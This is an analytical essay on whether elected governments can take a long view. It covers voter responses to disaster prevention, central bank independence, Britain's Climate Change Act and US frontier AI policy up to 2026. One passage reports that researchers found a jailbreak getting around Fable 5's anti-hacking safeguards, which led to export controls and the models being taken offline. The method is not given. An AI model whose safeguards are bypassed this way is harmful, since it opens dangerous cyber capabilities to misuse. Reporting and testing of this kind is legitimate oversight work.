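The developers' request is a problem for the view that they, rather than governments, should be the custodians of AI. They have the strongest claim to foresight, and they have concluded that it is not enough. In June, Amodei asked for the federal government to have the power to block frontier models that fail independent safety tests. That request is hard to reconcile with Schmidt's premise that nobody in government could get this right.

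The request does support a more limited claim, that the companies may be good at giving warnings even if they are bad at acting on them. They described the danger of recursive self-improvement in detail, using internal evidence that no legislature had.

The companies were asking government to coordinate them, but some of the most active legislators wanted the companies to do it themselves. On 4 September, the lead lawmakers behind what they called the three strongest state laws on frontier AI safety published a letter through the New York State Assembly (2026), in which they called on the developers to immediately set up a mutually agreed framework for pacing.

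The legislators had a practical reason, since a state can't bind developers in other countries or waive federal antitrust law. A national government can waive antitrust law and negotiate with other countries over their developers. It can also order every developer under its jurisdiction to stop at the same time, which removes the fear of losing to a domestic rival. No company has that power, however long-term its mission. But a government would need to know when to use it, and the companies hold much of the relevant evidence and for now decide how much of it outsiders may publish.

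## How elected governments neglect the future and how they bind themselves to it

Leading AI developers want governments to be able to slow the whole industry. A government would have to use that power before a disaster, when voters can't yet see what it has prevented. American disaster spending gives some reason to doubt that it would. Between 1985 and 2004, the federal government spent about 16 times as much on relief after natural disasters ($3.05 billion a year) as on preparing for them or preventing damage ($195 million a year).

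### Votes for relief, none for prevention

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested whether voters encourage this imbalance. They combined county results from the five presidential elections between 1988 and 2004 with records of disaster damage and federal spending. They compared each county with itself over time and allowed for national swings, so that counties that were always flood-prone or always Republican would not distort the result.

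The president's party won a larger share of the vote in counties that received more disaster relief. Raising relief in a county from $1 to $10 per person gained the party about 0.77 percentage points, and overall it gained one extra vote for about every $27,000 of relief. Spending on disaster prevention had no detectable effect on the vote.

Prevention did reduce damage, however. Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar spent on it saved about $7.37 within a single four-year election cycle. Because a levee keeps working after that, they also added up the savings from later cycles, reducing them by about a third each time to allow for interest and wear. These later savings came to about $15.

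Other researchers often cite the $15 figure, but the standard error of the underlying estimate implies a range of roughly $3 to $27. The figure is also an average for past projects, and if the government had already chosen the most urgent ones, the next dollar would save less. Even $3 would be a good return, yet over the same period the government moved away from prevention. It spent 28 cents on prevention for every dollar of relief before the 1988 election and 5 cents before the 2004 election, even counting firefighting grants that were mostly a response to terrorism.

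### Whether voters are impatient

Healy and Malhotra found little sign that voters were impatient, despite the word "myopic" in their paper's title. Impatient voters should respond most to money spent just before an election, but spending in the final year had about the same effect as spending over three years. Voters might also fail to reward prevention because they credit whoever is in office when the flood comes. But they didn't reward prevention projects that started and finished within one presidential term either. This test is weaker than the first, because a levee finished in one term may not hold back a flood until the next.

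Voters rewarded relief that went directly to individuals, such as farmers who had lost crops, but not relief that paid for shared benefits, such as clearing debris. They seem to have noticed the money they received themselves. Only 0.4% of prevention spending went to individuals, too little to show whether voters would reward prevention if more of the money were paid that way.

In *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) present the main challenge to the idea that voters don't want prevention. They surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and found that 69% would put prevention before relief and 20% would do the opposite. They also asked people to judge imaginary governors running for re-election, some of whom had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for prevention or relief. Spending more on prevention helped a governor 3.3 times as much as spending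 more on relief.

People may give more responsible answers in a survey than in a polling booth, so Gilens and colleagues also looked at real votes. They found 11 general-election referendums since 1990 in which state legislatures asked voters to approve measures purely for disaster prevention. Voters approved 82% of them, compared with 75% of all such referendums. The sample is small, and some votes came soon after a disaster, but the results don't suggest that voters object to paying for prevention.

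The two studies can be reconciled, because Gilens and colleagues told people exactly what each governor had done, which real voters rarely know. Relief follows a disaster that is already in the news, but few people hear about a flood that preparation prevented. Politicians may also misread the public. *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness*, a survey experiment covering state legislators and the public, found people equally interested in preparedness and relief. Gilens and colleagues cite evidence that legislators wrongly believe their constituents care more about relief.

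Publicity might therefore help. In the late 1990s FEMA, the federal disaster agency, ran Project Impact, which gave 57 communities grants for prevention and involved local businesses and leaders. Between the 1996 and 2000 elections the Democrats' vote held up 1.9% better in participating counties than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra treat this as only suggestive, since the counties may have differed in other ways. The Bush administration cancelled the programme in February 2001, on the day an earthquake struck near Seattle, where the programme reportedly helped limit the damage.

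Disasters also draw public attention to prevention, but the effect can fade. In late 2006, a year after Hurricane Katrina, 30% of New Orleans residents named repairing the levees, pumps and floodwalls as one of their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% named hurricane protection as their top concern. The two questions differed, so the true fall was probably smaller, but still large.

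### Distrust of long-term promises

Voters can also value prevention but doubt that a government will deliver it. In an experiment for *Do Voters Prefer Relief over Preparedness?*, Hartmann (2023) asked people in southern Malawi, where it floods almost every year, to choose between imaginary candidates with different records on disasters. They gave more credit for attempts at relief than for attempts at preparedness, but when they learned that the efforts had worked, they valued the two about equally. Hartmann concludes that voters think preparedness efforts are less likely than relief efforts to achieve what politicians promise.

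Such suspicion can be rational. *Preventing Prevention* (Gailmard and Patty, 2019) uses a mathematical model in which voters can't observe politicians' motives. As Hartmann explains it, a corrupt politician can profit from unneeded prevention contracts, so voters read spending on prevention as a possible sign of corruption. The country in the model therefore gets too little prevention, even though nobody is short-sighted. In the American survey, however, people did not find the risk of corruption or waste a very persuasive reason to prefer relief to prevention.

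The political scientists Alan Jacobs and Scott Matthews separated distrust from impatience more directly. They described to Americans a reform that would raise taxes and trim pensions now to prevent a funding crisis in Social Security, the public pension system. Some people read that the crisis was five years away, others that it was 40. Jacobs and Matthews (2013) report in *Far-sighted policymaking is hard. Here's how to make it easier* that support was nearly 20 percent higher when the crisis was five years away. But the longer delay lowered support only among people who had little trust in government. It also mattered much less to people who were told that the reform was a "simple matter of bookkeeping".

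People are also somewhat impatient. In *Policy discounting across and beyond the lifespan*, Barnfield (2024) asked 2,405 people in Britain to choose between imaginary policies that would save lives at different dates. Respondents aged 55 and over were 19 percentage points less likely to choose a policy that would save lives in 50 years than one that would do so within ten. But support didn't drop especially sharply for benefits that would arrive after the respondent's own death, and people generally preferred saving many lives later to saving fewer soon.

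The charge of electoral short-termism is partly right. Elections give officials weak incentives to prevent disasters, but voters' indifference to the future seems to be a smaller cause than their lack of information and trust. When governing AI, a government can publish evidence and set up institutions that make its promises more believable, but it could do little about voters who didn't care about the future.

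The kind of institution a government sets up also matters. *Why citizens don't like paying for public goods* (Jacobs and Matthews, 2015) reports later experiments in which people were more willing to pay for public investments if the tax went into a separate fund with a fixed purpose. Giving budget decisions to unelected, non-partisan officials did little to reassure them.

### When elected governments have invested

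In *Governing for the long term*, Jacobs (2011) uses pension policy in the United States, Britain, Canada and Germany to examine why elected governments sometimes accept costs now for later benefits. He identifies three obstacles to doing so: voters may notice the cost and punish the government, nobody can be sure what a policy will do decades later, and organised groups would often rather push costs onto each other than share them.

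Some governments have overcome all three. In 1983 Congress raised the full retirement age for Social Security from 65 to 67, in steps that end only in 2027. Almost none of the politicians who voted for it could expect to be in office when the last step took effect. But they were also responding to an immediate crisis, because the fund was within months of running short. They also placed most of the burden of the higher retirement age on people who were then too young to notice it.

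Canada's pension reform is better evidence that elected governments can be patient. In the late 1990s the federal and provincial governments agreed to raise contributions from under 6% of covered earnings to 9.9% by 2003, and to invest the surplus through a board independent of ministers. Workers and employers began paying more almost at once, long before the worst of the expected shortfall. Major changes to the plan need the consent of at least two-thirds of the provinces, representing two-thirds of the population, so a new federal government can't undo the reform by itself.

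### Central banks

Independent central banks are the best-known way for elected governments to bind themselves. The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott explained the problem in 1977. Suppose a government promises 2% inflation and workers agree to wages on that basis. The government can then cut interest rates before an election, which briefly raises employment while prices rise faster than wages. Workers who expect this will demand higher wages from the start, and the country ends up with higher inflation but no additional jobs. A government can avoid this by giving control of interest rates to people who don't need to win the election.

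Central bank independence seems to work. Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers found in 1993 that among 16 rich countries, those with more independent central banks had lower inflation and no worse growth. The economist Adam Posen objected that countries with strong opposition to inflation are more likely to create independent central banks, so independence may explain only part of the lower inflation.

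The US president nominates the Federal Reserve's seven governors, and the Senate confirms them. Their 14-year terms are staggered, so a president can't normally replace them all at once. In the earlier comparison of time horizons, a government had only a 60% chance of being in office to collect a benefit in year 6. A newly appointed governor can expect to still be in office that year unless the president manages to remove her.

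President Trump has tried to do that. In August 2025, after repeatedly demanding lower interest rates, he sought to fire Lisa Cook, a governor appointed by his predecessor. He accused her of mortgage fraud, which she denies. Rugaber (2026), in *What the Supreme Court's ruling in the Cook case means*, reports that the Supreme Court ruled 5 to 4 in June 2026 that a president can't fire a governor without a clear cause. Cook kept her job while lower courts heard the case. But the justices gave little detail about what counts as a cause, and they rejected the stricter standard her lawyers wanted.

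Trump tried again in October, when he set up a committee to investigate Cook and ordered her to attend a White House hearing on 5 November, according to PBS News' *Trump establishes committee to investigate Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook* (2026). Her lawyer replied that she had "no legal obligation" to appear, as CBS News' *Fed's Lisa Cook won't participate in White House hearing without changes* reports.

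The Fed has nevertheless continued to resist Trump. In June its rate-setting committee voted 12–0 against the cut he wanted, even though he had chosen its new chair, Kevin Warsh (Kuttner, 2026, *Kevin Warsh Decides Not to Be Trump's Toady*). Jerome Powell, the previous chair, stayed on as an ordinary governor, which denied Trump another vacancy. Williams (2026) warns in *Who really controls the Fed board?* that this could lead to a power struggle with Warsh. Still, Warsh's defiance of the president who chose him is good evidence that long terms and a clear task can change how people behave in office.

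Turkey shows what can happen when the protection fails. President Erdoğan, who wanted low interest rates, dismissed three central bank governors between July 2019 and March 2021. Annual inflation passed 85% in October 2022. Rising global energy prices contributed, but few other countries had inflation nearly as high.

The public can judge a central bank's performance more easily than it could judge an AI regulator's. Statisticians publish the inflation rate every month, which shows roughly how well the bank is doing, but there is no comparable measure of how close the world has come to an AI catastrophe.

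### Britain's Climate Change Act

Britain's Parliament passed the Climate Change Act in 2008 with only a few MPs opposed. It required the government to cut greenhouse gas emissions by 80% from their 1990 level by 2050, and in 2019 Parliament raised the target to 100%, counting carbon removed from the air. Because no minister will answer for a 2050 target, the Act also requires a legal limit on emissions, called a carbon budget, for each five-year period. The government must set each budget about 12 years in advance, so one government usually sets a budget that another has to meet.

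The independent Climate Change Committee recommends the budgets and reports to Parliament every year on progress, and ministers have to reply. The committee can't give ministers orders, but courts can enforce the Act. Environmental groups sued, and the High Court ruled in 2022 and 2024 that the government's plans for meeting its budgets were unlawful. The public has no similar way to enforce the mission of a Delaware public benefit corporation.

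Britain met its first three carbon budgets, and by 2024 its emissions were about half their 1990 level. Some of the fall required no deliberate sacrifice, because the financial crisis and the pandemic reduced emissions too. Replacing coal with gas and wind power was also cheaper than replacing gas boilers in millions of homes will be. In 2024 the Climate Change Committee found credible plans for only about a third of the cuts needed to meet the country's 2030 target.

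A government can also keep the target while weakening the policies meant to achieve it. In 2023 Rishi Sunak's government postponed a ban on new petrol and diesel cars from 2030 to 2035 without amending the Act, and the next government restored the earlier date. Anthropic and OpenAI have similarly kept their missions while dropping some of the promises meant to carry them out.

To lower the 2050 target itself, ministers must point to significant developments in climate science or international policy, take the committee's advice and win a vote in both houses. But Parliament can avoid these conditions by repealing the Act with an ordinary majority. Kemi Badenoch, the Conservative leader, promised in October 2025 to repeal it if her party wins power. That month New Zealand's government, whose 2019 climate law follows the British model, announced a much weaker target for methane from farming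 and waste. Almost every member of New Zealand's parliament had voted for the original law. Agreement between parties probably protected both laws better than their wording did, but it didn't last in either country.

### Commissioners for people not yet born

Some parliaments have appointed an official to speak for future generations. Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner since 2016, under a law that requires public bodies to consider the long-term effects of their decisions. The commissioner can review how they do this and make recommendations, but can't block a decision or fine anyone. A public body must take all reasonable steps to follow a recommendation unless it has a good reason not to or chooses another way to reach the same goal. It must also publish its response.

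The best-known test was a plan for a motorway around Newport that would have cost well over £1 billion. Sophie Howe, the first commissioner, argued that the government had not properly considered future generations. The independent inspector who ran the public inquiry recommended building the road, but the first minister, Mark Drakeford, rejected it in 2019 because of its cost and environmental impact. Howe may have influenced him, but his government was short of money and had reason to reject the road anyway.

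Israel's commissioner had a stronger position. The parliament, the Knesset, created a Commission for Future Generations in 2001 under a retired judge, Shlomo Shoham. He could demand information from government bodies and take time to prepare opinions on bills, which gave him some power to delay them. Members of the Knesset complained about the cost and interference in their work. They didn't replace Shoham when his term ended in 2006, and they abolished the commission in 2010.

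Hungary's parliament elected an ombudsman for future generations, Sándor Fülöp, in 2008. He could investigate complaints, obtain documents and intervene in court cases. Electing him required a two-thirds vote, which was supposed to ensure support from more than one party. In 2010, Viktor Orbán's Fidesz party and its ally won about 53% of the vote and 68% of the seats. They passed a new constitution, and in 2012 the ombudsman became a deputy to the general human rights commissioner, with much less power to act alone, and Fülöp resigned.

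The commissioners with more power to obstruct lost that power, while the Welsh office, which can only advise and embarrass, has survived. Politicians have an obvious reason to tolerate a watchdog that can't stop them, though three cases are too few to establish a rule.

### The same questions for public bodies and company trusts

Governments' commitments vary in precision as much as companies' do. Outsiders can tell when a carbon budget or a 2% inflation target has been missed, but the Welsh duty to consider the future is nearly as vague as OpenAI's promise to benefit humanity, which makes a breach hard to prove. Commitments also differ in how much politicians give up by making them. Politicians who leave interest rates to a central bank lose a tool that could help them win elections, but a parliament loses little by creating an adviser it can ignore.

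| Body | Who appoints its members | What is public | What it takes to abolish it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Federal Reserve Board | President, with Senate approval | Rate decisions at once, minutes after three weeks, transcripts after five years | An act of Congress |
| European Central Bank's executive board | Leaders of EU countries | Decisions at once, accounts of meetings after about four weeks | A treaty change that every member state ratifies |
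| British Climate Change Committee | UK and devolved ministers | Advice, annual reports and ministers' replies | An ordinary majority in Parliament |
| Welsh commissioner | Welsh ministers | Recommendations, responses and a major report before each election | An ordinary majority in the Welsh parliament |
| Hungarian ombudsman, 2008 to 2011 | Two-thirds of parliament | Findings and recommendations | Two-thirds of parliament, which one alliance held |
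| Anthropic's trust | The existing trustees | Trustees' names, but not all the rules in October 2026 | Unclear; some accounts say 85% of stockholders' votes |

A high threshold helps only if nobody already controls most of the votes. Fidesz and its ally had two-thirds of the seats in Hungary's parliament, and Anthropic's founders start with 50.1% of the general vote. The European Central Bank has the best protection in the table because any one of the EU's 27 countries can block a change.

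Opponents can also weaken a body without abolishing it. The Knesset left its commissioner's post empty for years, and Anthropic's trust went months without filling a board seat that would have restored its majority. Deadlines for filling vacancies might protect a body as much as a higher threshold for abolishing it.

Public bodies are more open than AI companies. Anyone can read the law that created the Climate Change Committee, and a party that wants to repeal it has to defend the plan in public, whereas xAI gave up its public benefit status without an announcement. British and Welsh ministers choose the people who will judge them, so Anthropic's trustees are appointed more independently of the people they are supposed to restrain. But voters can remove the ministers, while nobody outside Anthropic's trust elects the trustees.

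Congress now has less freedom to create a body like the Fed for AI. On the day of the Cook ruling, the Supreme Court also held that presidents may fire the heads of other independent agencies without cause, even where Congress has required one. *Supreme Court says Fed's Cook can keep her job for now* (Sherman, 2026) reports that this second ruling overturned a 91-year-old precedent and that its logic extends to agencies overseeing labour relations and product safety. Congress could still give an AI regulator a long-term goal and require it to publish its findings. But a president who wanted a model released sooner could probably dismiss the regulator's leaders for delaying it.

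## United States federal AI policy across two presidencies

Federal policy on frontier AI lacks the Federal Reserve's protection from political change. Presidents have made most of it by executive order, an instruction to government agencies that needs no vote in Congress and can be revoked at once by a successor. President Biden required developers of the most powerful models to report to the government. President Trump ended that requirement on his first day back in office, and within 18 months his administration was influencing when two leading developers could release their models.

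### The 2023 order

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. According to Covington's *Biden Administration Releases Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2023), the order's reporting duties relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents some power over industry for national defence. Developers had to tell the Commerce Department which very powerful models they were training or planned to train, how they protected the weights, and what happened in red-team tests, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. These duties didn't let the government block a model's release, even if the developer reported alarming results.

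Until the department wrote its own definition, the duties covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for a model trained mainly on biological sequences. Companies also had to report computing clusters theoretically capable of 10^20 operations per second (Federal Register, 2023). At full speed, such a cluster would take a million seconds, or a little under 12 days, to reach 10^26 operations. The government could therefore have learned about a cluster before anyone trained such a model on it.

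No publicly known model was thought to have crossed the main reporting threshold in 2023, so Biden's reporting rules were aimed at future models. He also ordered a study of how AI could increase biological risks and told officials to develop screening for orders of synthetic DNA. This is decent evidence that an elected government can look ahead, even with an election a year away. It is weaker evidence of patience, because the reporting duties fell on a few rich companies and probably lost Biden very few votes.

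The threshold would have needed updating. In December 2026, Kaplan disclosed for Anthropic that most of the Claude models released that year fell below it. A government still using the original figure would have missed those models. The Commerce Department had the power to change the figure, but it worked slowly. In September 2024 it proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, and it had not finished the rule when Biden left office.

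### Revocation and a renamed institute

Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, as his formal notice to Congress in the U.S. House of Representatives' *House Document 119-28* confirms. Three days later he signed the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025), which aims to keep the United States the global leader in AI. He told his advisers in the new order to identify any actions taken under Biden's order that might hinder that goal, according to the National Law Review's *The Impact of AI Executive Order’s Revocation Remains Uncertain*.

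The Trump administration narrowed the government's work on AI safety but didn't end it. It kept the AI Safety Institute, which Biden's administration had set up in the Commerce Department to test models. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He made it the industry's main contact for voluntary testing and directed it to focus on demonstrable dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, assess foreign AI systems, and resist foreign rules that might burden American companies.

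### The signing Trump cancelled

The administration became more interested in testing after Anthropic revealed Mythos Preview in April 2026. By early May it was considering a plan for the Pentagon to test models before federal, state and local governments used them, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). Kevin Hassett, a senior economic adviser, suggested a licensing system like the one for new drugs, and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, publicly rebuked him.

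The order officials drafted was much milder. It would have let developers choose to give national security agencies access to their most advanced models up to 90 days before release. Kahn (2026) reports in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* that Anthropic and OpenAI both indicated support. Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May, but he called off the signing that day, when some of the executives he had invited were already on their way to Washington.

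Trump told reporters he "didn't like certain aspects" of the AI executive order and feared losing America's lead over China. Between Wednesday night and Thursday morning, he had spoken with Elon Musk, Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg, and David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had recently stepped down as Trump's AI adviser. A source told Axios that Trump "just hates regulation" and that the order was "just something doomers wanted" (Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026)).

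Sacks had reportedly indicated earlier that week that he would not oppose the order. He then warned Trump that voluntary testing could become licensing in practice, and that a future administration could make it compulsory. Musk's position is harder to explain, because his company xAI had agreed earlier in May, along with Google and Microsoft, to let CAISI test its models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). Musk may have been comfortable with an agreement xAI could leave but not with a presidential order.

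Some of the people who spoke to Nextgov said that several chief executives couldn't attend the ceremony (Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026)). That might have delayed the event, but it doesn't explain Trump's own objections.

### The order of 2 June

Twelve days later Trump signed a nearly identical order. The main change that Lennett (2026) identifies in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* is a cut in the government's access period from 90 days to 30.

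Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, required agencies by 1 August to create a classified process for testing how well models can carry out cyberattacks and similar work, and to set the level at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework through which developers could ask whether a model is covered, give the government access to it, and help choose "trusted partners" to receive it early.

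Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026) points out that the 30 days come before a model's release to those partners, not its release to the public. If partners get a model three weeks before everyone else, the government could have it for up to 51 days before the public does.

The order says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or approval before release. Just Security argued that Trump could not lawfully have created such a system without authority from a new or existing statute. The order is also narrower than Biden's, which tried to anticipate several dangers. Trump was responding to one that had already appeared, and his order defines covered models only by their cyber capabilities. The ability to help make a biological weapon or dramatically speed up AI research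 would not be enough for a model to be covered.

### Export controls on Anthropic's models

Ten days after signing an order that ruled out licensing, the Trump administration forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most powerful models. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reconstructs what happened. Anthropic had released Fable 5 on 9 June with safeguards against its use for hacking. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a jailbreak, a way around those safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on 11 June during a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

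The next day the administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models. Lutnick then sent a letter requiring government approval before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Under export rules, giving software to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, and the requirement would also have applied to its own foreign employees, so by 10 p.m. it had taken both models offline for everyone.

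Officials said the jailbreak unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow, that people could do the same things with other available models, and that applying the same standard to every developer would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground" because Congress hadn't written the relevant powers for publicly accessible AI systems.

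The jailbreak was probably not the only reason. Anthropic had given the government a list of 111 organisations that would receive Mythos, and later added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. The Washington Post reported that the NSA was pushing for emergency controls before Anthropic released Fable 5. The administration was already fighting Anthropic over the company's designation as a supply-chain risk.

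The models were offline for several weeks. Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the government worked with Anthropic to strengthen security before the models became available again. Officials had reportedly demanded safeguards that nobody could bypass. Many experts say that no known method can achieve this, so the government almost certainly settled for less.

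### OpenAI's delayed release of GPT-5.6

On 26 June OpenAI announced that, at the government's request, it would at first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Altman called this "bad news" because the company had planned to give everyone access that day. According to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI said it didn't think this kind of process should become the long-term default, but that cooperating was the best way to get to a wider release.

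The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July, and OpenAI went ahead the next day, after a 13-day delay. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, gives this chronology and mentions no specific flaw like the one in Fable 5. The think tank, which is critical of Trump, argues that OpenAI complied because it had seen what happened to Anthropic.

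That is plausible, and the fear of export controls would explain why a voluntary request worked so well. But the request also suggests that the administration was not only retaliating against Anthropic, because officials delayed OpenAI's product even though Altman had sat beside Trump at an international summit nine days earlier. They did treat OpenAI more gently, making a request before release rather than issuing an ultimatum afterward, as they had with Anthropic.

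Some supporters of lighter regulation reached a similar conclusion about licensing. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on the day of OpenAI's announcement, says its author warned when Trump signed the June order that it would actually create a compulsory approval system.

### The framework nobody outside can read

The White House said it completed the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August, officials went through the framework with a larger group of companies, which agreed to the arrangement, Nolan reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (2026). Only participating companies get the details (Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under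 wraps* (2026)).

What the public knows comes mainly from people briefed on those meetings, who described these terms to Axios' *Scoop* (2026):

- It covers closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, if they are state of the art and pose national security risks. It doesn't clearly define either condition.
- It excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download.
- Several officials review each model, instead of a single agency.
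- During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who uses it and limits on employees' access.

Nolan takes the last of these terms to mean that a company's staff would have limited use of the model during the review, although the term could also refer to government employees. If Nolan is right, the rule could matter a great deal, because developers use unreleased models to speed up their research. A company that submitted its model would lose some of that help for up to 30 days, putting it at a disadvantage to rivals that stayed out of the voluntary process. Officials reduced this disadvantage by asking for models that are nearly ready for release, which a developer may already have used internally for months.

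Excluding open models leaves a large gap. Nolan notes that the models Washington worries about most include open ones from the Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. A voluntary American process could hardly have controlled those, but the exclusion also applies to open models from American developers.

Outsiders can't judge how well the framework has worked because they don't know its thresholds, which partners get early access, or which models officials have reviewed under it. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that a coalition of groups from the left and right had asked the White House to publish the framework. It was still secret in mid-October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). *White House Restricts Public AI Safety Reports Amid Security Concerns* (Mahasenan, 2026) reports that the White House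 also directed CAISI in June to stop publishing its evaluations of advanced models.

The government has good reason to keep some test results secret, since they could show attackers what a model can do, but hiding the procedure is much harder to justify. Here the government is less open than Anthropic, which publishes its safety policy. The Center for American Progress points out that an administration could secretly give one political party early access to a powerful model before an election. There is no evidence that this has happened, but nobody outside the process could rule it out.

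### Why policy kept changing

| Change | Best-supported explanation | Other likely influences |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025: Biden's order revoked | Change of president | Belief that rules slow innovation |
| Spring 2026: officials draft a testing order | New evidence about model capabilities | Public worry about AI |
| 21 May 2026: signing cancelled | Lobbying of a president who disliked regulation | Competition with China |
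| 2 June 2026: shorter review period signed | Continuing concern about capabilities | Compromise with opponents; the midterms |
| 12 June 2026: export controls | The Fable 5 jailbreak | Distrust of Anthropic; fear of Chinese access |
| 26 June 2026: GPT-5.6 restricted | Concern about capabilities | OpenAI's fear of similar controls |

The change of president is the clearest cause of any reversal. Trump campaigned on revoking Biden's order and revoked it within hours of taking office. Reversal by a successor is a different problem from electoral short-termism. However much Biden cared about the next 50 years, his order would still have lasted less than 15 months, because his party lost an election and Congress had not put the reporting duties into law.

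New evidence best explains why an administration opposed to regulation wanted testing at all. NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* reports that more powerful models, particularly Mythos Preview, had "spooked some federal officials". The evidence explains the timing less well, because officials already knew about Mythos when Trump cancelled the signing, and no comparable public discovery accounts for his change of mind 12 days later.

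The evidence that lobbying in May led to the cancellation is strong but circumstantial. The calls came just before it, and Trump then repeated one of the callers' main arguments. The lobbyists won a delay and may also have won the shorter access period, but they didn't stop the order.

Competition with China pushed policy toward both less and more government control of AI. Trump publicly gave it as his reason for rejecting the testing order in May, and three weeks later officials' suspicions about a Chinese connection helped turn them against Anthropic. Because the same concern can justify either approach, it doesn't explain either decision well by itself.

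The November midterms are the most direct test of electoral short-termism, and there is little evidence that they influenced the cancellation. A Future of Life Institute poll of Republican voters, published the day after, found that 79% wanted the government to test AI models before release and 87% wanted it to be able to block models that threatened national security. More than 60 Trump loyalists, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, had asked him that week to require testing and approval. If Trump had been thinking mainly about the midterms, he would have had good reason to sign in May.

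He signed in June, and growing hostility to AI in his own party may have helped persuade him. But the officials and advisers quoted by reporters talked about security, China and regulation, not the election. The poll also calls for some caution, because the institute campaigns for stricter rules and respondents give up nothing by supporting a test.

In the May episode, voters seem to have wanted some prevention, and people who run AI companies helped to delay it. This doesn't fit the usual complaint that voters punish politicians for prevention. Kahn names Musk and Zuckerberg, both of whom were developing advanced models, as leaders of the campaign against the order. Anthropic and OpenAI were on the other side, so the whole industry isn't to blame. Still, a government's planning horizon can be short partly because AI developers lobby to keep it short.

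### What lasted

In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the government access to major new models for testing before and after release. The Trump administration renamed the AI Safety Institute but kept the testing agreements, and Google, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026.

The agreements probably lasted because they required little of either side. Developers get free testing from experts, and the government learns what is coming without having to pass a law. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies weaknesses in the early agreements, which didn't require test results to be public and didn't cover every frontier developer. Kahn adds that CAISI's experts don't always have access to the classified information they need to judge a threat.

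Both presidents also wanted to use AI for cyber defence. Biden's order told two departments to run pilot projects in which AI would find and fix flaws in government software. Trump's order created a clearinghouse to coordinate similar work across government and industry. Policies whose benefits officials can see fairly soon have fared better than the duty to report on models that might become dangerous later.

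### Federal policy and company policies compared

Not counting attempts to override state AI laws, federal policy on frontier developers changed at least five times between October 2023 and August 2026: the revocation, Trump's replacement policy, the June order, the export controls and the framework. Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy eight times in about the same period. OpenAI published its safety policy in December 2023 and replaced it in April 2025. Google DeepMind published one in May 2024 and revised it twice in 2025.

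These counts favour the government, but they give a corrected definition the same weight as a complete reversal. A better measure is how long each side's most demanding commitment lasted. Anthropic's promise to pause stayed in its written policy for 29 months, about twice as long as the federal reporting duty lasted, although Anthropic weakened the promise with a broader exception after 13 months. Honouring the promise would also have been a far greater burden than filing the reports.

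The government looks better than Anthropic when judged by how each changed its policy in 2026. As evidence of danger grew, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause in February, while the Trump administration moved from opposing controls to imposing them in June. The government could do this partly because it didn't have to worry that Anthropic's customers would leave for a rival. But it acted against individual companies, without published criteria, and Trump or his successor could stop just as abruptly.

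The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* recommends legislation because "executive measures can be undone as easily as they are made" and a law would also bind the next administration. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan proposal, would put oversight of frontier AI under civilian leadership. Nolan reports that Lori Trahan, its co-sponsor, argued that the work belongs in a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned".

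## AI laws in California and the European Union, and how developers lobbied on them

California and the European Union have both passed statutes that deal with catastrophic risks from AI. Statutes are harder to undo than executive orders, because a president can cancel an order in a day but repealing a statute takes another vote of the legislature. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a strict bill, SB 1047, in September 2024 and signed a milder one, SB 53, a year later. The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024 and has been able to enforce the rules for the most capable models since August 2026. The developers' lobbying on these laws is evidence of their time horizons, because a company that cares about a distant danger should accept some expensive rules against it.

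### The bill Newsom vetoed

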